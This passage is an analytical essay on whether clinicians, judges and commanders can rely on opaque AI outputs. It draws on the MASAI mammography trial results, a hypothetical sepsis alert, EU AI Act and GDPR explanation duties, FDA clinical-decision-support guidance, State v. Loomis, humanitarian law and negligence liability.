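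Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) give two other differences between aspirin and algorithms in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Many algorithms change as they receive new data, while aspirin keeps working the same way. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature. A hospital can deal with the first difference by accepting only tested updates. Because of the second, whoever chooses an opaque model should be able to explain why a readable one would not do, which is close to Rudin's position.

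### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can benefit from a system they don't understand comes from breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the other:

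1. A neural network gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious spots. The radiologist first reads the images without the marks and then with them.
4. The radiologists decide whom to recall for further tests.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of cancers found between screenings were calculated from the published rates.

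| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

These results strongly support London and Durán. The radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms, without having to follow the network's computation. Because the women were randomly assigned to a procedure, differences between them are unlikely to explain the results.

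The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, and that decrease could be due to chance. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would have surfaced later or never caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, which is somewhat reassuring.

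### One flagged mammogram

The software may place a woman's mammogram in its highest category, "extra high risk", which is meant for the top 1 percent. The radiologist can't use the trial's sensitivity of 80.5 percent to judge whether to believe this flag, because it measures the share of cancers that the software and the radiologists found together.

Springer Medicine reports more relevant figures from the trial's interim results. The software put 490 examinations in this category. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. A woman with this flag therefore had about a 28 percent chance of a cancer diagnosis at that screening, or 72 percent if a radiologist also recalled her.

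The radiologists had instructions to recall everyone in this category except obvious false alarms, yet they cleared 301 of the 490. Recalling all of them would have raised the number of false alarms from 53 to as many as 354. The trial's success thus depended on radiologists rejecting most of the software's strongest warnings. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision and discard flags that look wrong.

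The radiologists could reject so many marks because they had another way to evaluate them. Each mark points to a spot on the image, which a radiologist can judge as she would any other. If she recalls the woman, further tests will usually show whether the mark was right. The clinician at Bed 4 has only a number, which doesn't point to anything she can examine.

### The charge of a double standard

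John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand explanations from machines that they don't demand from each other. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) describes this as a possible double standard, because human explanations are sometimes inadequate too.

Peters (2022) reviews the psychological evidence behind the argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Experts have similar trouble. Clancey found that physicians struggled to justify medical rules they followed themselves.

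Zerilli concludes that a simplified explanation of a model's output can be good enough. He proposes that it should help people predict the system's outputs at least as well as human reasons help them predict human decisions. This standard is sensible, but some popular methods may not meet it. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP was little better than guessing for predicting how an output would respond to a changed feature.

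Peters replies that giving a reason affects what a person does next. A doctor who says she withheld antibiotics because the patient's lactate was normal commits herself to that reason, and she will try to treat the next patient consistently with it. A LIME explanation does not change the model it describes. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than machines, which is plausible. The claim leaves open how often doctors act on the reasons they give, and a sepsis model with fixed weights is already more consistent than any doctor.

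Colleagues can also question a doctor, train her and hold her responsible. A question may bring out a fact she forgot to mention, and a conversation may correct one mistake without disturbing the rest of what she knows, whereas retraining a model to fix one error may change its other outputs. The clearest difference is that only a person can bear responsibility. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgment and know enough about what the system does. In their example, security software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the operator looks at the video and sees no weapon. This works because, as with mammograms, the person using the system can check its output against the image herself.

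Machines are easier to examine in other ways. A tester can change one entry in a defendant's record and rerun a risk model as often as she likes, but a judge asked to decide the same case again would remember it. Professions also have checks on human judgment that don't depend on explanations. For example, Swedish screening normally uses two radiologists because one alone misses more cancers.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that people often accept judgments no one can fully explain, but those judgments are usually subject to other checks. Equal treatment would mean giving software comparable checks. Stricter ones may even be justified, since a radiologist's blind spot affects only her own patients, while a fault in a widely used model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

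### When the clinician and the system differ

Bjerring and Busch's duty to follow the better system does not settle disagreements in the system's favor, because the side that is more accurate overall may be right in only a small majority of them. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 patients and finds that its sepsis software was right about 910 of them and its clinicians about 870. If they gave different yes-or-no answers for 100 patients, the software must have been right for 70 of these and the clinicians for 30 to produce the gap of 40. If they differed on 200 patients, the split would be 120 to 80.

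The patient in Bed 4 presents a particular kind of disagreement, an alert for someone who looks well. The 100 disagreements might divide like this:

| | Patients | Software right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, but the clinician sees no sepsis | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| No alert, but the clinician suspects sepsis | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The software is better overall, but most of the alerts that clinicians doubt are false. Still, 15 of the 40 patients with doubted alerts (38 percent) had sepsis. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 10 percent, the clinician should usually act on a doubted alert even though it is probably false.

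A reliabilist would tell her to do that, even without knowing why the score was high. But this advice depends on a record of similar alerts. Without one, good results across all patients, or at another hospital, don't justify believing this alert.

Someone who thinks understanding is necessary would tell her to find out what raised the score. Mangalam and Kiyono suggest testing whether the prediction would change if, for example, the patient's lactate were lower. If the score fell sharply when she removed an irrelevant drug from the medication list, she would have a good reason to discount it. Mangalam and Kiyono also say that a clinician who can't interpret the score must either follow it blindly or ignore it. This goes too far, because the record of 15 in 40 lets her give the alert some weight without understanding it.

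On Zerilli's view, a clinician should treat the software's score roughly as she would a colleague's remark that something seems wrong with a patient. She would take the remark seriously if the colleague's hunches were usually good, but she would also ask what the colleague had noticed. She could accept the software's explanation of its score only if it met Zerilli's standard of prediction.

For sepsis, this advice will often lead to the same action, because all three positions can recommend another blood test and closer monitoring, which are cheap. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise describes a good user as someone who forms her own view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and verifies any conflict. The positions differ more in Mary's case, where the recommended treatment is irreversible and a quick test may not settle the question. A reliabilist could advise surgery if the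 ranking had done well in trials, while Bjerring and Busch would say that Mary still can't make an informed choice.

### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute depends on how far test results carry over to new settings. A drug acts on human bodies, which are fairly similar across hospitals, but a model works with records and images, which also depend on equipment, staff and local habits. Blackman and Veerapen quote an objection to London based on a model for diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of its images unusable. The sepsis model's results also varied widely between hospitals.

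Mammography software has a better record, though the benefit varies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the share of recalled women who had cancer rose with AI in three countries: from 22.6 to 33.6 percent in Denmark, from 24.8 to 28.3 percent in Sweden (in MASAI's interim results) and from 14.9 to 17.9 percent in Germany. With AI, a recall in Denmark was still almost twice as likely to mean cancer as one in Germany. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other trials but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions. One, for example, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists.

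Blackman and Veerapen call for better testing and openness about how developers built a model, rather than explanations of its outputs. They argue that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that a doctor who knows about the training data can compare her patient with the people in it. They are right about explanations, but the doctor can compare only what someone recorded. A table of patients' ages would not have revealed that a network was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

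Understanding could help to find such faults, so it matters whether the available explanations are true to the model. The asthma graph in Caruana and colleagues' additive model was part of the computation, so a fault that a doctor saw in the graph was a real fault in the model. A post-hoc explanation may be wrong in the unusual cases where a clinician most needs it. If only post-hoc explanations are available, no one can reliably follow the advice to find the reason first, and a false reason may do more harm than none.

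Pierce and colleagues propose a compromise in which accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, provided that researchers keep looking for causes to improve care for future patients. But they say users must also know exactly what a system predicts, which is often unclear. A review they cite found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury in the models that predict it. A reliabilist should accept this requirement, since nobody can test whether a prediction is accurate without knowing what would count as a correct one.

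Neither condition holds for the patient in Bed 4, because results from other hospitals are a poor guide and the score comes without a trustworthy reason. Her hospital could still collect the record its clinicians need by asking them to note whether a patient looks ill before they open the score, and later counting how many of the alerts they doubted were correct.

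## What the law expects users to be able to interpret

Several bodies of law expect professionals such as clinicians to be able to interpret the outputs they use, or expect someone to explain those outputs to the people affected.

### Correct interpretation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on **high-risk** systems. They include software that scores creditworthiness or helps judges apply the law, and many medical devices. Leaving the final decision to a person does not take a system out of this category. Under draft guidelines that Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarizes, only the system's intended purpose counts, whether or not a human is involved. (Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt.)

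Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use, and lists what the system must enable them to do. Developers can supply part of what each item requires.

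| What the overseer must be able to do | What developers can supply | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Test results, including results for subgroups | Results from the user's own workplace |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings and training | Good evidence that awareness is enough |
| Interpret the output correctly | The scale, the definition of the outcome, calibration data | A reliable reason for this particular output |
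| Disregard or reverse the output | The option to do so | A basis for deciding when to do so |

Developers can easily meet the requirement that users be able to "correctly interpret" an output if this covers only what Barot calls understanding an output, such as knowing the scale. Few opaque systems could comply if it also covers evaluating whether the output is sound for a particular patient. The wording allows the narrower reading, because it requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and refers to the interpretation tools available. But the overseer must also be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which favors the broader reading.

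The overseer also has to catch the errors that are hardest to detect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other safeguards, such as risk management, data governance and accuracy. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain despite these safeguards. A fault that the developer's tests missed, such as reliance on chest drains, is unlikely to be obvious to a doctor looking at one X-ray.

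Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices and therefore most sepsis software.

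Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older model for years without these protections. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new records counts as a significant change.

The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, employers must now support the development of "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, a stricter rule in Article 26 will require them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

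### The customer refused a €10 phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives some people a right to an explanation. If a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025.

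A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company claimed that it had told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

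In 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done what was required, so she went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she got for each factor
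- the ranges within which different entries count the same.

He or she also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The right exists so that people can contest decisions. Disclosing the algorithm would end the secrecy, but CK still couldn't contest the decision because she wouldn't understand how the model works.

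The Court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for any model. Suppose applicants need a score of 50 and CK has 46. The company could tell her that she would have scored 52 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. CK could then correct the entry if it was wrong, or argue that time at an address has little to do with whether she can pay €10 a month.

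The technology can therefore meet much of this demand, even for a black box. But a counterfactual such as "had you been ten years older" would give CK grounds for complaint without helping her get a contract. Companies that rely on LIME or SHAP may also have trouble with the word "actually", because the explanations these methods produce can misdescribe the model.

If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

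### When a person makes the final decision

The right to an explanation in CK's case covers only decisions that count as fully automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since the SCHUFA judgment, a credit score counts as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Oddly, this means an applicant's claim to an explanation becomes weaker as a bank employee evaluates the score more carefully.

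Article 86 of the AI Act could close this gap because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most uses in Annex III, unless another EU law already provides it. It would probably not cover a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis alert, because most sepsis alert software falls under Annex I.

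The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. Its practical effect is doubtful for now, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, so a bank that keeps its scoring system unchanged might not owe anyone this explanation for years.

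A bank could also satisfy a narrow reading of Article 86 without explaining its model, for example by telling an applicant that the score counted heavily and that her existing debts counted against her. But the European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. That would require the bank to explain the score itself, which its employee may be unable to do if the score came from another company.

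### The American test for clinical software

US law asks whether a professional can check a recommendation for herself. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
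3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, recommends how to meet the fourth condition. The developer should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and tested, and what data was used. The software should also display relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected entries. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

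Two examples in the guidance illustrate the difference. One program suggests follow-up options for patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk per day. It meets the condition because it displays both inputs, compares the patient with similar people in its database and points out days without data. Another program suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails the condition, although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. The program also gives her no information about the key variables behind its recommendation.

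Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate. The law thus allows for some recommendations that clinicians can't check, and gives a regulator authority over them instead. This seems a sensible division of labor, but a regulator can only assess how a product performs in general, and the clinician still has to decide about one patient.

Like sepsis alarms, other software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved the discussion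 of urgency from the third condition to the fourth but left the overall approach unchanged. The guidance still does not define which decisions are time-critical.

The fourth condition could also encourage poor explanations. A developer might add a SHAP list of "key variables" to help its product avoid regulation. If the list misdescribed the model, the clinician would be using misleading information to check a product that the regulator had not reviewed.

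### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

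Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how the tool had weighed the information about him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

The court did set limits. Judges may consider the scores, but they may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. A report that contains the scores must also warn the judge that:

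- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- no one had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its developers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These are good warnings, but a judge can't use them to interpret the score in front of her. If she learns that nobody has tested the tool locally, she has reason to doubt the score but can't tell whether the true risk is higher or lower. Correct inputs are not enough either, since an accurate arrest record can still reflect biased policing. The requirement for independent reasons is probably the most useful safeguard, though a judge who has already seen "high risk" may find it easier to think of reasons for a long sentence.

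The Wisconsin court ruled without knowing how COMPAS weighed its inputs. Under the procedure in CK's case, a company can't withhold such information from the court, even if the person concerned never sees all of it.

### Judging whether an attack is lawful

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to their use. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

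The ICRC holds that these duties bind people and that a commander can't transfer them to a machine. She may use software to inform her judgment, but she must be able to assess whether its output is a good enough basis for the specific attack.

A reliable average doesn't verify an individual target. Suppose a system proposes 100 vehicles as targets, each with 85 percent confidence that it is an enemy tank, and the figure is perfectly calibrated. About 15 of the vehicles are then something else, and some could be carrying civilians. A commander who approved all 100 because of the 85 percent would have done nothing to find those 15. To verify a target, she needs further evidence, such as drone footage, and it should not come from images the software has already used.

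Proportionality is even harder to reduce to a score, because it requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage, and no training data contain an agreed answer. Software can help with parts of the assessment, such as estimating how many people are in a building. But an estimate based on mobile phone signals may miss young children, and a commander who doesn't know where the number comes from can't correct for that.

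The law does not require commanders to be certain. Courts assess a commander's decision by the information reasonably available to her at the time, and the duty to take "feasible" precautions allows for the pressure of combat. But armies want AI-based decision support systems largely because they are fast. If a system produces targets faster than the staff can verify them, the army is partly responsible for the lack of time, which makes it a poor excuse for failing to verify.

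### Justifying a decision either way

When a patient comes to harm and sues for negligence, a court typically asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. An alert without reasons makes it awkward for her to defend either following it or dismissing it. She can't give a medical reason for following an alert that turned out to be wrong, and if she dismissed a correct one, the patient's lawyer can show the court the warning she ignored.

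Dismissing an alert carries more legal risk than following it. In the invented hospital record, clinicians doubted 40 alerts, and 15 of those patients had sepsis. Dismissing all 40 could lead to 15 serious claims, while treating all 40 would mean 25 unnecessary courses of antibiotics, which rarely end in court. Doctors who fear liability therefore have a reason to follow the alert. Treatment is also the right medical choice here, because the 37.5 percent risk of sepsis is above the hospital's 10 percent treatment threshold. If only 2 of the 40 had sepsis, the risk would be 5 percent, below the threshold, but a doctor worried about lawsuits might still treat.

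Liability pressure can also favor standard care. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI system's advice had harmed a patient. When the system advised standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised departing from standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability. Doctors are therefore safer following advice that confirms standard care, but they are exposed whether they accept or reject unusual advice, even though that is where an accurate system could help most.

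A doctor can still justify her decision with evidence about the software when the software gives no reasons for its output. She could write in the patient's record that 38 percent of doubted alerts at this hospital turn out to be correct, so she ordered blood cultures and started antibiotics. Courts already accept this kind of reasoning for laboratory tests whose chemistry the doctor couldn't explain. To justify dismissing an alert, she could record a test showing that the score depended on an irrelevant entry.

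The two justifications depend on a count of past alerts and a way to rerun the model, which only the hospital or the developer can provide. If they provided neither, it would be unfair to blame the doctor alone. A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. The patient can still sue the doctor for how she used the software.
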